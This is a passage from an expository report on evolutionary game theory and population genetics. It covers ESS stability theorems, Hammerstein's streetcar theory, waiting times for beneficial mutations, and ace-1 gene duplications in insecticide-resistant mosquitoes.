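M invades if it lies close to the haemoglobin gene and dies out if it lies on another chromosome. In both cases, the average fitness of M's carriers must exceed 0.84 for M to invade. Recombination neither creates nor destroys copies of M, so it influences the outcome only by changing which haemoglobin alleles accompany them. In the earlier haploid example, recombination did more harm to the favourable pair of alleles because it broke up the pair itself.

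Eshel and Feldman connected this result with game theory. Suppose that the genes affect the probability of choosing one of two behaviours, such as Hawk and Dove. An animal's expected payoff then changes in a straight line with that probability, so the average fitness of a group of animals facing the same population equals the fitness of an animal with their average phenotype. Write x for the average phenotype of the population and y for that of the mutant's carriers, once the proportions have settled. In the notation of the ESS conditions, the invasion fitness of the mutant is

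λ = w(y, x)/w(x, x).

The number of genotypes, the dominance of one allele over another and the recombination fraction affect λ only through x and y. If every alternative phenotype does worse against x than x does itself, no mutant can have an invasion fitness above 1, whatever its linkage or genetic background. If some phenotype does better, an allele that produces it in all its carriers will spread, again whatever its linkage. With fixed payoffs, whether a mutant can invade therefore depends on whether any phenotype does better against x than x does, which is the question behavioural ecologists were already asking.

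Van Cleve draws on this work to state a two-part theorem. Any phenotype that an externally stable equilibrium produces is an ESS. Conversely, if an internally stable equilibrium produces an ESS, that equilibrium is also externally stable. The theorem applies to large, randomly mating diploid populations with selection on survival and any recombination fraction above zero, up to 0.5 (free recombination). Both loci may have several alleles at the equilibrium. The mutant must be rare, but its effect on behaviour may be large or small.

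The formula cannot always predict whether a mutant will spread. At the Hawk–Dove ESS, every alternative strategy has the same payoff as the incumbent, so every mutant has an invasion fitness of exactly 1. If the types reproduce asexually, the tie-break in the definition of an ESS determines whether the mutant spreads. Sexual reproduction complicates this, and Van Cleve notes that in such ties the link between invasion fitness and the ESS depends on the details of the genetics.

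The theorem also depends heavily on the range of mutants allowed. In the earlier haploid example, A and B are each harmful alone but beneficial together, so a population of ab resists either mutant when it arises by itself. This does not contradict Eshel and Feldman, because an externally stable equilibrium must resist every possible mutant allele, including a single allele that gives ab individuals the AB phenotype. If no such allele can arise, the population may stay at ab indefinitely.

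Uri Liberman's *External stability and ESS* (1988) extended the analysis to more than two loci. According to Van Cleve, this work "probably" extends the theorem to any finite number of loci. The counting argument gives some reason to think so. With more loci, a mutant can occur with many more combinations of alleles, and recombination reshuffles them in more complicated ways, but each copy still survives or dies with its carrier. The mutant's growth factor is still the average fitness of its carriers divided by the population mean, and linkage and the size of the mutant's effect matter only through that average.

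### Resisting mutants and arriving at an ESS

External stability concerns a population at the equilibrium. A population elsewhere might never reach it, so biologists who use the ESS to predict behaviour also need a reason to expect convergence. *Long-Term Evolution, Short-Term Evolution, and Population Genetic Theory* (Eshel et al., 1998) examines this question for systems with many loci. Bergman, Eshel and Feldman circulated it as a working paper in 1997. The paper assigns most of population genetics to the short term, treats the long term as where population genetics and game theory meet, and discusses convergence to an ESS as a long-term process.

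Eshel and Feldman make a bolder claim in their 2001 chapter. According to Millstein, they concluded that short-term models reach individual local optima only under special and often unrealistically simple assumptions, whereas long-term phenotypic change converges to local optima "with probability 1". They assume a constant environment, which Millstein considers a severe restriction.

Mutation size matters for convergence to an ESS in a way that it does not for resistance to invasion. For example, the ESS might be to play Hawk half the time, while every animal in an asexual population plays Hawk 30% of the time. A mutant that plays Hawk 40% of the time has an advantage as long as the population average is below 50%. The average stays below 50% even when every animal is a mutant, so the mutant replaces the original type and the population moves closer to the ESS. A mutant that always plays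 Hawk also invades, but it stops spreading at a frequency of about 29%, when the average reaches exactly 50%. The population then contains two types, neither of which plays the ESS. Only a succession of small mutations takes the population to the ESS as a single type.

Van Cleve calls a state convergence stable if mutants that bring nearby populations closer to it can invade and mutants that take them further away cannot. When payoffs do not change linearly with the trait, as is usual for traits such as body size, a population may evolve towards a phenotype that mutants can then invade, and a phenotype that resists every mutant may be one that no population would evolve towards.

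### Eighteen terms for stability

By 1996 theorists were using "stable" for so many of these properties that the word had become confusing. Eshel counted eighteen terms for evolutionary stability in population dynamics. Different theorists gave the same term different meanings, and used different terms for practically the same concept. Eshel recalled that twenty-five years earlier the field had one well-defined concept that everybody recognised.

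Eshel thought that the muddled vocabulary reflected a more serious confusion about what theorists were modelling. He proposed to sort the concepts by asking whether a process is short-term or long-term, and whether it concerns changes in phenotypes or in genotypes. The examples used so far can illustrate all four combinations:

| | Phenotypic change | Genotypic change |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term | Lifelong Hawks and Doves approach equal numbers | The sickle-cell allele approaches 20% |
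| Long-term | Small mutations bring the share of Hawk closer to one half | A third allele replaces A and S |

These distinctions resolve some apparent disagreements. A population geneticist who calls the sickle-cell equilibrium stable is referring to the frequencies of A and S, which does not contradict a behavioural ecologist who says that it cannot last because new alleles will arise. Similarly, Lewontin reported that Eshel's early ESS results rarely matched the stable equilibria of genetic models. If those models had a fixed set of alleles, they described short-term evolution, and one would expect a mismatch wherever the existing alleles could not produce the ESS.

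The vocabulary remained complicated afterwards. Van Cleve's 2020 paper notes that different branches of theory call versions of long-term evolution a "trait substitution sequence", "sequential fixation" or a "streetcar" process. Game theorists call a phenotype that does strictly better than any rare alternative a strict ESS, while W. D. Hamilton, studying sex ratios in the 1960s, called a sex ratio that no alternative could invade "unbeatable".

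## The streetcar theory and its stability results

By the 1990s, theorists could work out whether a given mutant would invade a given equilibrium. Hammerstein wanted to know where a long series of invasions could end. He compared an evolving population to a streetcar that makes several temporary stops before it reaches a final stop, where it stays for much longer. The population settles at a short-term equilibrium until a suitable mutant arises, then moves to another equilibrium. In the passage that Birch quotes, the temporary stops "depend strongly on genetic detail", whereas the final one is "mainly determined by selective forces at the phenotypic level".

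The sickle-cell models make up a line of this kind. Suppose that a population with only the normal allele A acquires S, then a third allele that protects in one copy but kills in two, and then a fourth that protects all its carriers and harms none of them:

| Alleles present | Mean fitness | Newborns with the best phenotype |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0% |
| A and S | 0.84 | 32% |
| A, S and the third allele | 0.86 | 48% |
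| The fourth allele | 1.00 | 100% |

If the fourth allele had arisen first, the population would have gone straight from 0.80 to 1.00. Predicting the intermediate stops requires knowing the genotypes and the order in which the mutations arose, but the last row follows from the fitnesses of the phenotypes alone.

Hammerstein called the theory a "reconciliatory mental exercise" between geneticists and biologists who study whole organisms. He kept the models that geneticists had used against the behavioural ecologists, including those in which mean fitness falls, but he asked which resting points can survive long-run mutation instead of where the existing alleles lead. His 1996 paper, which he described as a draft of a unified theory, built on the work of Eshel, Feldman and Liberman, and above all on *Game theory and evolutionary biology*, his 1994 handbook chapter with Reinhard Selten.

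### From genotypes to strategies

The 1996 model has n loci and allows any interaction among them. An individual's genotype determines the probability that it plays each strategy in a game. An individual with one genotype might play Hawk 60% of the time, and changing an allele at one locus could raise or lower that probability by an amount that depends on the alleles at all the other loci.

In n-locus models generally, an egg or sperm is a list of n alleles, and an individual is a pair of lists. Let g(i) be the frequency of list i among the eggs and sperm that form a generation, and let w(j, k) be the fitness of an individual made from lists j and k. Such an individual passes on a mixture of its two lists. Write R(j, k → i) for the probability that the mixture is list i, which depends on the recombination fractions. With random mating, the frequency of list i in the next generation, g′(i),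 satisfies

W × g′(i) = the sum of g(j) × g(k) × w(j, k) × R(j, k → i) over all pairs j, k,

where W is mean fitness. Ten loci with two alleles each give 1,024 possible lists, so a complete description of the population needs 1,023 frequencies. In the Hawk–Dove game, all that matters to an animal about its opponents is one number, the probability that a random opponent plays Hawk. The streetcar theory uses that one number to identify the final stop.

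### Stability of the phenotype

Whether a population state is a final stop depends on the definition of stability. Hammerstein required the state to be phenotypically stable against the effects of every mutant allele expected in the long run. In the usual language of dynamical systems, a requirement of this type applies to a population at an equilibrium with average phenotype x. If any one of these alleles is introduced at a sufficiently low frequency, the average phenotype must stay as close to x as one likes and eventually return to x.

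This condition applies to behaviour and allows gene frequencies to change. Many mutations alter DNA without altering the organism, and selection cannot remove an allele that makes no difference. If stability required every gene frequency to return to its old value, no population would ever be stable. Under the phenotypic definition, a population remains at its final stop even if such an allele persists or becomes common, as long as the animals behave as before.

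The definition is also demanding, because it covers all the mutants of the long run. Like external stability, it rules out the sickle-cell equilibrium.

Franz Weissing, a theoretical biologist whose article followed Hammerstein's in the same journal issue, summarised the theory in two results:

1. Only a population at a Nash equilibrium can be long-term stable.
2. If everyone in the population has the same phenotype, the population is long-term stable exactly when that phenotype is an ESS.

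A behavioural ecologist can check both conditions from payoffs, without knowing n, the dominance relations or the recombination fractions.

### Why a population must leave any other stop

The first result follows from counting copies of a single allele. Suppose that a population is at an equilibrium with mean fitness W, and that some available phenotype y would have a higher fitness, w(y) > W. Assume also that mutation can produce an allele M, at any one of the n loci, that gives every carrier the phenotype y whatever its other alleles are. This is the only assumption the proof makes about mutation, and the proof fails without it.

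Let m be the frequency of M. To find its frequency in the next generation, m′, add up the equation above over all the lists that contain M. However recombination rearranges the lists, a parent with one copy of M puts it into half of its eggs or sperm, and a parent with two copies puts it into all of them. The recombination fractions therefore drop out of the sum. Since every carrier has fitness w(y), what remains is

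m′ = m × w(y)/W.

In the two-locus example of the previous section, a mutant's fate depended on whether it was inherited with A or with S, because its effect on fitness differed between them. The allele M has the same effect on fitness whichever alleles it is inherited with, so recombination does not change that effect.

The formula holds whether M is rare or common, because carriers with two copies have the same phenotype as carriers with one. If the population's behaviour stayed close to what it was before M arose, the fitness of y would stay above the average by almost the same margin, so M would increase by almost the same factor in every generation and eventually every animal would carry it. Every animal would then have phenotype y, which contradicts the assumption that behaviour barely changed. The population was therefore not phenotypically stable.

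All the phenotypes present at a final stop must therefore be equally fit. If one of them did better than the average, an allele that gave all its carriers that phenotype could invade. The sickle-cell equilibrium is not a final stop, because the protected AS type does better than the others.

Moran's phenomenon fails the test too. In Felsenstein's two-locus example, selection and recombination together lowered mean fitness from 0.951 to 0.775, although individuals heterozygous at both loci had a fitness of 1.1. A new allele that gave all its carriers the phenotype of those individuals would increase by a factor of 1.1/0.775, or about 42% a generation. Moran's result holds for the alleles in his model, but the low point is only a temporary stop if mutation can supply such an allele.

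### How special the mutant has to be

For convenience, the proof uses an allele that overrides the whole genetic background, but a much less powerful mutant can also invade if its carriers do better than the population average while it is rare.

This requirement is modest in a game with two behaviours. If Hawks earn more than Doves, any allele whose carriers play Hawk slightly more often than the population average will spread. With more than two behaviours, a mutant's advantage is the sum, over all behaviours, of the change in how often it uses each one multiplied by what that behaviour earns. A mutant that makes the opposite changes has an equal and opposite advantage. So if the population uses every behaviour, and the behaviours earn different amounts, every small change that selection opposes has a reverse that it favours. Hammerstein therefore required a sufficiently wide range of potential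 mutants. This is a condition on the whole supply of mutations, and whether it holds in nature is an empirical question.

Dominance is a bigger problem. Suppose an allele raises fitness by 19% in individuals with two copies and has no effect in those with one. While it is rare, almost no individual has two copies, so selection hardly acts on it. Starting from one copy in 10,000, it would take about 53,000 generations to reach a frequency of one half. The protective allele in the previous section, which had a similar advantage with only one copy, took 59 generations. In an infinite population the recessive allele still spreads eventually, so the equilibrium is still not a final stop. In a real population, chance would probably remove the allele long before selection had much effect.

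### From 30% Hawk to 50%

The Hawk–Dove population with alleles D and E illustrates the argument under frequency dependence. It plays Hawk 30% of the time, and at that frequency a Hawk earns 1.1 and a Dove earns 0.7.

Let a new allele G make all its carriers play Hawk 40% of the time. They earn

0.4 × 1.1 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.86,

and the residents earn

0.3 × 1.1 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.82.

G therefore spreads, even though its carriers have neither the best possible phenotype nor the highest fitness in the population. An animal that always played Hawk would earn 1.1, and the DE heterozygotes, which play Hawk 60% of the time, earn 0.94. But DE parents have many DD and EE offspring, which never play Hawk, so D and E each do worse than G when averaged over all the animals that carry them. Since the population never plays Hawk more than 40% of the time on average, Hawk continues to earn more than Dove,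 and G spreads until it has replaced both older alleles.

The population now consists of a single genotype that plays Hawk 40% of the time. A Hawk earns 0.8 here, a Dove 0.6 and the average animal 0.68. An allele whose carriers play Hawk half the time would earn 0.70, so this is another temporary stop. The whole journey looks like this:

| Alleles present | Share of Hawk play | A Hawk earns | A Dove earns | Average payoff |
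|---|---|---|---|---|
| D and E | 30% | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.82 |
| G | 40% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.68 |
| An allele for 50% Hawk | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

In the last row both behaviours earn the same, so no mutant can do better than the residents. With the general payoffs given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, where the prize is worth V and an injury costs C, the rule for every row fits in one expression. If the population plays Hawk with probability x, a rare mutant that plays it with probability y earns

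(y − x) × (V − xC)/2

more than the residents. This is positive when the mutant departs from x in the direction of V/C, negative when it departs in the other direction, and zero for every mutant when x equals V/C. The genes do not appear in the expression. They determine which values of x the population stops at along the way, and how long it stays there.

### The monomorphic case

At the last stop, every mutant has the same payoff as the residents while it is rare. Being at a Nash equilibrium does not determine whether a mutant then spreads, so the second result uses the ESS.

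Suppose every animal plays x, x is an ESS, and a mutant allele appears. Animals without the mutant still play x. Because x is an ESS, an animal that plays x earns more than the average when the population's average behaviour differs slightly from x. The animals without the mutant therefore do better than average, and the carriers as a group do worse. Since almost every copy of a rare allele is in a carrier with just one copy, the allele declines. The number of loci that influence the behaviour does not matter, because the argument only divides the population into animals with and without the mutant.

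Suppose 2% of the animals carry a mutant allele and play Hawk 70% of the time, while the rest play it half the time. The average frequency of Hawk rises to 50.4%. A Hawk then earns 0.488 and a Dove 0.496, so the carriers earn 0.4904 and the residents 0.4920. The mutant's disadvantage is tiny, and it shrinks as the allele becomes rarer, because the allele itself causes the shift in behaviour that puts it at a disadvantage. With a baseline fitness of 2, selection alone would need roughly 14,000 generations to reduce the allele's frequency from 1% to 0.1%. Throughout that time, the population's behaviour would be within half a percentage point of the ESS. This population would fail a definition of stability that required the mutant to disappear quickly, but by the phenotypic definition it has hardly moved.

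If x is a Nash equilibrium but not an ESS, the population can leave it. This happened in the game at the start of the report, where mutants took over because they earned more when they met one another. So for populations with a single phenotype, the ESS condition is necessary as well as sufficient.

The restriction to one phenotype matters because the proof relies on all the animals without the mutant behaving alike. In a polymorphic population, a mutant also changes the proportions of the older genotypes, which may shift the average behaviour in ways that depend on the genetics. Weissing saw little hope of finding a game-theoretic test of stability for such populations. The second result also does not identify which ESS a population will reach if the game has more than one.

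### What the final stop maximises

When fitness does not depend on frequency, the first result also implies that mean fitness is as high as it can be at a final stop. Each phenotype then has the same fitness in every population, and at a final stop no available phenotype has fitness above the mean. The mean can equal the highest fitness only if every individual has that fitness, so everyone has the best phenotype. In the sickle-cell line, the final stop is the last row, with a mean fitness of 1.

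With frequency dependence, an allele can invade even though its spread lowers the average payoff. In the Hawk–Dove journey, the average payoff falls at every step, although each invading allele does better than the residents at the time. A mutant that plays Hawk more often gains at its opponents' expense, but once its descendants make up the whole population, they impose that loss on one another.

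Birch finds that biologists conflate four claims when they write that selection maximises fitness. Two are about the population's mean fitness, and two are about each individual having the best phenotype available to it. In each pair, one claim describes the equilibrium and the other describes the direction in which the population moves. He argues that none of the four claims entails any other. At the sickle-cell equilibrium, for instance, mean fitness is at a maximum but most individuals lack the best phenotype.

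Birch thinks the streetcar theory makes one of the four claims tenable, namely that individuals have the best available phenotype where the population comes to rest, provided that "rest" means the final stop. The theory does not show that populations reliably move towards that stop. He also points out how heavily the theory relies on mutation. A defender of the theory has to admit that selection alone often cannot get past a genetic barrier, so this version of adaptationism needs mutation as much as selection.

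Alan Grafen later tried to do without mutation in his Formal Darwinism project. He proves that, if no mutations occur, every organism has the best phenotype from a specified set exactly when no gene frequency is expected to change and there is no phenotype that selection favours or would favour if it were present. The sickle-cell equilibrium fails the second condition because selection favours malaria resistance, so Grafen does not count it as an equilibrium. A colony of only AS individuals does count as one, although half of its children will have inferior phenotypes. Grafen conceded that there seems to be "an element of evasion" in how his results handle such cases.

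Birch thinks Grafen and Hammerstein did something similar, since each defines equilibrium to exclude populations with inferior phenotypes. But the two definitions treat the AS colony differently. In the streetcar theory, it is not at any kind of stop, because its behaviour and allele frequencies change within a generation or two. That seems the more natural classification, but it requires an assumption about which mutations will occur.

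### Other payoffs and other mating systems

Weissing gave a fairly general argument that both results extend well beyond simple pairwise contests, to fitnesses that depend non-linearly on the population, to many loci, and to a broad range of mating systems.

Non-linear payoffs arise wherever an animal competes with the population at large and not with one opponent at a time. The two-part definition of an ESS, which compares payoffs against S with payoffs against M, does not fit such cases. Day and Taylor give a condition that does. Let W(y, z) be the fitness of an individual with trait y when the population mean is z, and let a small proportion ε of the population have trait y while the rest have trait x. The mean is then z = εy + (1 − ε)x, and x is an ESS if

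W(y, z) < W(x, z)

for every other trait y, provided that ε is small enough. As ε shrinks to zero, z approaches x and the inequality becomes W(y, x) ≤ W(x, x), which is the Nash condition.

The sex ratio is a standard example. If the population produces a proportion z of sons, a mother who produces a proportion y of sons can expect a number of grandchildren proportional to

y/z + (1 − y)/(1 − z),

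because all the sons together and all the daughters together have the same number of children. Suppose that 30% of the young are sons. A mother who follows the population scores 2, and a mother with 40% sons scores 2.19, so an allele that gives mothers this ratio spreads. When half the young are sons, every mother scores 2 whatever she does, just as every strategy earns the same at the Hawk–Dove ESS. Day and Taylor's condition decides the tie. If a tenth of the mothers produce 40% sons, the population's share of sons falls to 49%, and these mothers score 1.993 while the others score 2.001. Equal numbers of sons and daughters are therefore an ESS.

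Fitness may also be non-linear in the animal's own trait, as it often is with body size. In a varied population, the average fitness then differs from the fitness of an average individual, so we can no longer write W as w(x, x). The proof of the first result still holds because it compares the mutant with W itself. M grows by a factor of w(y)/W however fitness depends on the trait or on the population. The proof requires only that fitness not jump when the population changes slightly.

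The number of loci dropped out when the equation was summed over lists, and the mating system largely drops out too. In a self-fertilising plant, a new allele soon occurs in double copies, which random mating would produce only rarely. This makes no difference for an allele such as M, because one copy has the same effect as two. It helps a recessive allele, because selection can act on it while it is still rare. The calculation would change under a mating system in which relatives also interact with one another more often than by chance. Carriers would then often meet other carriers, and the payoff of y against itself would matter from the beginning.

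The counting argument depends on fair inheritance. Some alleles get into more than half of the eggs or sperm of a parent that carries a single copy. If an allele gets into 60% of them, its growth factor while rare is 1.2 × w(y)/W, so it can invade a population at an ESS even when its carriers are up to a sixth less fit than the average.

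## Mutation supply and time

In the streetcar theory, a population leaves a temporary stop when a mutant arises that does better than the average, however long that takes. The theory assumes that mutation will eventually supply a wide enough range of alleles, and that the phenotype they lead to will still be the best one when they arrive. Whether real populations meet these conditions depends on their size, how often the useful mutation occurs, how much it helps, and how quickly the environment changes.

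### Waiting for one useful mutation

In an infinite population, an allele with an invasion fitness above 1 always spreads. In a real population it begins as a single copy, and even a useful copy may vanish because its carrier dies young or happens to pass on the other allele. J. B. S. Haldane worked out the odds in 1927. Suppose that each copy leaves 1 + s copies on average in the next generation, and that the actual number varies at random around this average (a Poisson distribution). Let π be the probability that the descendants of one copy never die out. They die out only if the descendants of every daughter copy do, so

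1 − π = e^(−(1 + s)π).

When s is small, the solution is close to π = 2s, so an allele that raises its carriers' fitness by 1% has about a 2% chance of becoming established. Even the hypothetical haemoglobin allele that protected all its carriers, with a 19% advantage, would disappear about seven times out of ten.

A diploid population of N individuals has 2N copies of each locus. If each copy mutates to the useful allele with probability μ per generation, 2Nμ new copies appear in each generation, and a fraction 2s of them go on to reach a frequency of 100%, which geneticists call fixation. Successful copies therefore arise at a rate of 2Nμ × 2s = 4Nμs per generation, and the average wait for one is

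1/(4Nμs) generations.

McCandlish and Stoltzfus (2014), in *Modeling Evolution Using the Probability of Fixation*, trace models of this kind back to 1969 and note that biologists often use them without regard to their assumptions. With μ = 1 in 100 million and s = 0.01, population size makes a great difference:

| | N = 100,000 | N = 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| A new copy appears | every 500 generations | every 5 generations |
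| Average wait for a copy that will fix | 25,000 generations | 250 generations |
| Time that copy then takes to fix | about 2,300 generations | about 3,200 generations |

Waiting times follow an exponential distribution, so a population has a 37% chance of waiting longer than the average and a 5% chance of waiting more than three times the average. For an animal with one generation a year, 25,000 generations would reach back into the last ice age.

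The assumed mutation rate is roughly right for one particular change at one position in the DNA. If a hundred different changes would produce the same phenotype, μ is a hundred times larger, and the wait in the smaller population is 250 generations. But N in the formula should be the effective population size, which measures how strongly chance affects allele frequencies and is usually smaller than the number of animals. Lynch (2022), in *Evolution as a Population-Genetic Process*, puts it at about 10,000 for some vertebrates and close to a billion for some bacteria. At 10,000, the wait for one particular change is 250,000 generations.

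The last row of the table uses Lynch's formula for haploids, (2/s) ln N, which is close enough for diploids here. In the smaller population, a useful mutation can easily finish spreading before the next one arrives. In the larger one, the next arrives long before the first finishes, so a wait of 250 generations for a useful mutation does not mean an improvement every 250 generations. Useful mutations on the same chromosome then compete with one another, and harmful mutations nearby hold them back. Lynch reports theoretical work in which the rate of adaptation in large populations rises only with the logarithm of population size.

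The calculation assumes that one mutation is enough. If the improvement needs two changes that are each harmful alone, the first must persist at low frequency until the second occurs in one of its copies. For two sites that recombination does not separate, Lynch gives the rate of success as 8Nμ²b/c, where b is the fitness advantage of the pair and c is the fitness loss from either change alone. With N = 10 million and both b and c equal to 0.01, the average wait is 125 million generations. If each change is harmless alone, the wait falls to about 180,000 generations. These figures are pessimistic for nearby sites, because a single mutation event changes both more often than independent mutations would. But a population that can improve only through such a pair may stay at a temporary stop for longer than most species last.

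### Which mutations arrive first

Mutation produces some changes far more often than others. Stoltzfus (2018), in *Understanding bias in the introduction of variation as an evolutionary cause*, simulated populations that could evolve in either of two directions. One mutation raised fitness by 2% and the other by 1%, but the weaker mutation occurred up to a thousand times as often. In populations of 1,000, when the weaker mutation arose sixteen times as often, populations evolved in its direction eight times as often as in the other. This matches the waiting-time formula, which implies dividing the ratio of the mutation rates (16) by the ratio of the advantages (2).

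Stronger selection did not make the fitter mutation more likely to win. Stoltzfus varied the two mutations' advantages over a 200-fold range while keeping one twice the other, and the results stayed the same. In small populations the two mutations are rarely present at the same time, so selection seldom acts on the difference between them. When he started the populations with both mutations already present at a frequency of 0.5%, the fitter one nearly always won, however biased the mutation rates were.

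Adaptation in the laboratory can follow the same pattern. Stoltzfus cites a 1997 experiment by Cunningham and colleagues, who grew the virus T7 with a chemical that causes mutations. The virus adapted eleven times through changes that cut a protein short, and each time the mutation was of the type the chemical causes most often.

In the streetcar theory, such biases mostly affect the order of the stops. A population that has fixed the weaker mutation can still acquire the stronger one later, unless the weaker one has moved it to a different local peak. But the wait may be long. If the stronger mutation arises a hundred times less often than the weaker one, it takes a hundred times longer to appear, on average.

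### Gains too small for selection

Chance also limits how close a population can come to the best phenotype. The figure of 2s for a mutant's chance of fixation holds only when selection is strong compared with chance. A more general formula is

2s/(1 − e^(−4Ns)),

where s is negative for a harmful mutation. A mutation with no effect on fitness has a chance of 1/(2N), or 5 in a million when N is 100,000. At that population size, the formula gives these chances:

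| Size of effect on fitness | Chance that a helpful copy fixes | Chance that a harmful copy fixes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 200 in a million | practically none |
| 1 in a million | 6.1 in a million | 4.1 in a million |

Selection has almost no influence on the mutations in the second row. If harmful mutations of this size arise twice as often as helpful ones, they also fix more often, and the population slowly becomes less fit even though selection always favours the better allele. Lynch calls this limit on selection the drift barrier, after genetic drift, the random change in allele frequencies. It lies roughly where Ns equals 1.

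Mutation bias and drift together determine how much time a population spends with the worse of two alleles. If β is the rate of mutation towards the better allele divided by the rate away from it, the long-run share of time is

1/(1 + βe^(4Ns)),

provided that mutations are rare. With N = 100,000 and β = 0.5, a population has the worse allele 57% of the time if the difference in fitness is one in a million, 3.5% of the time if it is one in 100,000, and practically never if it is one in 10,000.

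The streetcar theory's results assume a population large enough to ignore drift. In a finite population, drift can prevent it from settling exactly at the final stop, though in the Hawk–Dove game this effect is small. As a population approaches the ESS of 50% Hawk, mutants that would bring it closer have a shrinking advantage. When the population plays Hawk 49% of the time, a mutant that plays it 50% of the time earns an extra 0.0002, about 0.008% of its fitness if the baseline is 2. In a population of 10,000, Ns is then 0.8, near the limit of what selection can act on. Drift may therefore leave the population about a percentage point from the ESS, which is too small a difference to notice in the field.

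Traits that depend on many sites of tiny effect can end up much further from the optimum. Lynch considers 100,000 sites on one chromosome, each affecting fitness by one part in 100,000. If the sites recombined freely, a population of 500,000 would have the better allele at nearly all of them. Without recombination, selection at each site interferes with selection at the others, and in the simulations most sites have the worse allele. Lynch concludes that the most common phenotype need not be the best one, even if selection has never changed.

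### When the best phenotype changes

In their 2001 chapter, quoted by Birch, Eshel and Feldman wrote that the long-run argument predicts optimal outcomes only if "the regime of selection acting on the trait under study remains invariant" while the population moves slowly from one genetic equilibrium to the next. For shorter conflicts, such as those in a newly colonised niche, they expected a population to be near a short-term equilibrium but not a long-term one.

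The fitness of each phenotype can change as long as the rules of the game stay the same. In the Hawk–Dove game, fitness can vary with the frequency of each strategy, but the value of the prize and the cost of injury must stay constant. If the prize doubled in value, the ESS would move from half Hawk to all Hawk, and a population that had just reached 50% Hawk would have to start evolving again.

Suppose that the rules hold for 1,000 generations, and that the population needs a mutation with an advantage of 1%, arising at the rate assumed above. A population of 100,000 has only a 4% chance of producing a successful copy in that time. A population of 10 million will almost certainly produce one, but the mutation needs some 3,000 generations to spread completely, so it will probably still be rare when the rules change. A biologist would most likely find either population near a short-term equilibrium,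 as Eshel and Feldman expected. This would change if the advantage were 20% or more, because such a mutation is more likely to survive chance loss and spreads much faster.

A change in conditions can also shorten the wait. Mutation keeps reintroducing harmful alleles, and an allele that reduces its carriers' fitness by 1% settles at a frequency of about μ/0.01. In a population of 10 million, that is about 20 copies. If new conditions give the allele a 1% advantage instead, it has a one in three chance of becoming established from those copies, without any new mutation. A population of 100,000 would usually have no copies. According to McCandlish and Stoltzfus, the founders of population genetics thought evolution relies largely on variation already present, and how often it has to wait for new mutations is still unsettled.

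A population may also leave a temporary stop without any mutant invading, because a change in the environment can remove the stop itself. If malaria disappears, for example, people with one sickle-cell allele lose their advantage, and selection slowly removes the allele.

### Insecticide resistance in mosquitoes

The imaginary mutant that ends the sickle-cell stop has a close counterpart in mosquitoes. Organophosphate insecticides kill mosquitoes by blocking an enzyme that the nervous system needs, encoded by the gene *ace-1*. A resistance allele, R, changes one amino acid so that the insecticide no longer binds, but the change also reduces the enzyme's activity by more than 60%. This is a case of pleiotropy, in which one gene affects several traits, and it is a common reason why a mutation that solves one problem creates another. *Forty Years of Erratic Insecticide Resistance Evolution in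 the Mosquito Culex pipiens* (Labbé, Berticat and colleagues, 2007) gives the fitness of mosquitoes with two R alleles as 0.89 where nobody sprays, compared with 1 for mosquitoes with two copies of the normal allele, S. Only carriers of R survive heavy spraying.

At moderate doses, RS mosquitoes may do best because they have some resistance and the R allele harms them less than it harms RR mosquitoes. As in the sickle-cell case, they do not breed true. In 1954 Haldane suggested that a gene duplication could solve this problem. An error in the exchange between chromosomes can put an R copy and an S copy side by side on one chromosome. A mosquito that inherits such a chromosome from each parent has both alleles and passes both to all its offspring.

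Milesi, Weill and colleagues (2017), in *Heterogeneous gene duplications can be adaptive because they permanently associate overdominant alleles*, tested the idea in laboratory cages. They kept *Culex pipiens* larvae crowded, which reveals the fitness disadvantage of R, and exposed each generation to an insecticide for 24 hours. The first experiment used only the R and S alleles, with R starting at 20% in three cages and 80% in three others. The frequency of R converged on about 68% in all six, as expected if heterozygotes are the fittest. Applying the formula for the sickle-cell equilibrium to the fitnesses estimated from these cages gives 66%. In a second experiment, R settled at 73% under the original dose and 24% under half that dose, so the equilibrium frequency depended on the strength of selection.

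They then started three cages with the duplication at 5%. After ten months, or roughly twenty generations, its estimated frequency was 72%, and 93% of the mosquitoes had the heterozygote's phenotype. Without the duplication, random mating could not have made more than half of any new generation heterozygous. The experiment is strong evidence that such a mutant spreads when it is present, but it does not show how long one takes to arise, because the researchers put the duplication in the cages.

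Evidence from wild mosquitoes suggests that the wait for a new mutation can be short. Milesi and colleagues count at least thirteen duplicated alleles in *Culex pipiens*, most of which arose independently. *Insecticide resistance to organophosphates in Culex pipiens complex from Lebanon* (Osta and colleagues, 2012) describes one from Beirut whose carriers it calls "permanent heterozygotes". *Despite structural identity, ace-1 heterogenous duplication resistance alleles are quite diverse* (Claret and colleagues, 2024) reports at least nine in two populations of malaria mosquitoes. The temporary stop may help to produce the mutants that end it, because it keeps many RS mosquitoes in the population, and an unequal exchange in these mosquitoes can join the two alleles.

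The duplications have not always ended the stop, however. Labbé and colleagues analysed samples from 1986 to 2002 along a line from the sprayed coast near Montpellier, in southern France, to the unsprayed country inland. The duplicated form was rare until about 1993 and then spread quickly. The researchers expected it to replace R, but around 1996 it levelled off at about 22% on the coast. They found two different duplications. Mosquitoes with two copies of the same one mostly died as pupae or when they emerged as adults, and the survivors had few young, whereas mosquitoes with one copy of each did well. Each duplication probably carries its own recessive defect, either because it broke a neighbouring gene or because a harmful mutation lay close by.

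R, S and both duplications now coexist, an outcome Labbé and colleagues compare to a dead end. They argue that a better duplication would have little chance of spreading, since the existing ones barely reduce fitness in single copy. By the rule for invasion, however, a sound duplication would have an advantage equal to what the defective ones lose when two copies of the same one are paired, which is lethal. In every other combination it would do as well as they do. If each defective duplication has a frequency of about 11%, the advantage is roughly 10%, which is large. A sound duplication already exists in Martinique, where it is close to fixation. Mutation supply or migration may explain better than selection why one had not taken over in Montpellier.

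*An ace-1 gene duplication resorbs the fitness cost associated with resistance* (Assogba et al., 2015) reports that a duplication in the malaria mosquito gives less resistance than R alone, so its success must come from its lower fitness cost. *Evolutionary trade-offs associated with copy number variations in resistance alleles* (Milesi, Claret et al., 2022) describes another type of repair in *Culex*. One resistance allele has three copies of R in a row, which give it 1.7 times the enzyme activity of a single copy and raise the dose needed to kill half the larvae about threefold. The paper also reports that mixed duplications do best at intermediate doses but do worse than R at high ones. The best phenotype, and therefore the streetcar's final stop, changes with how heavily people spray.

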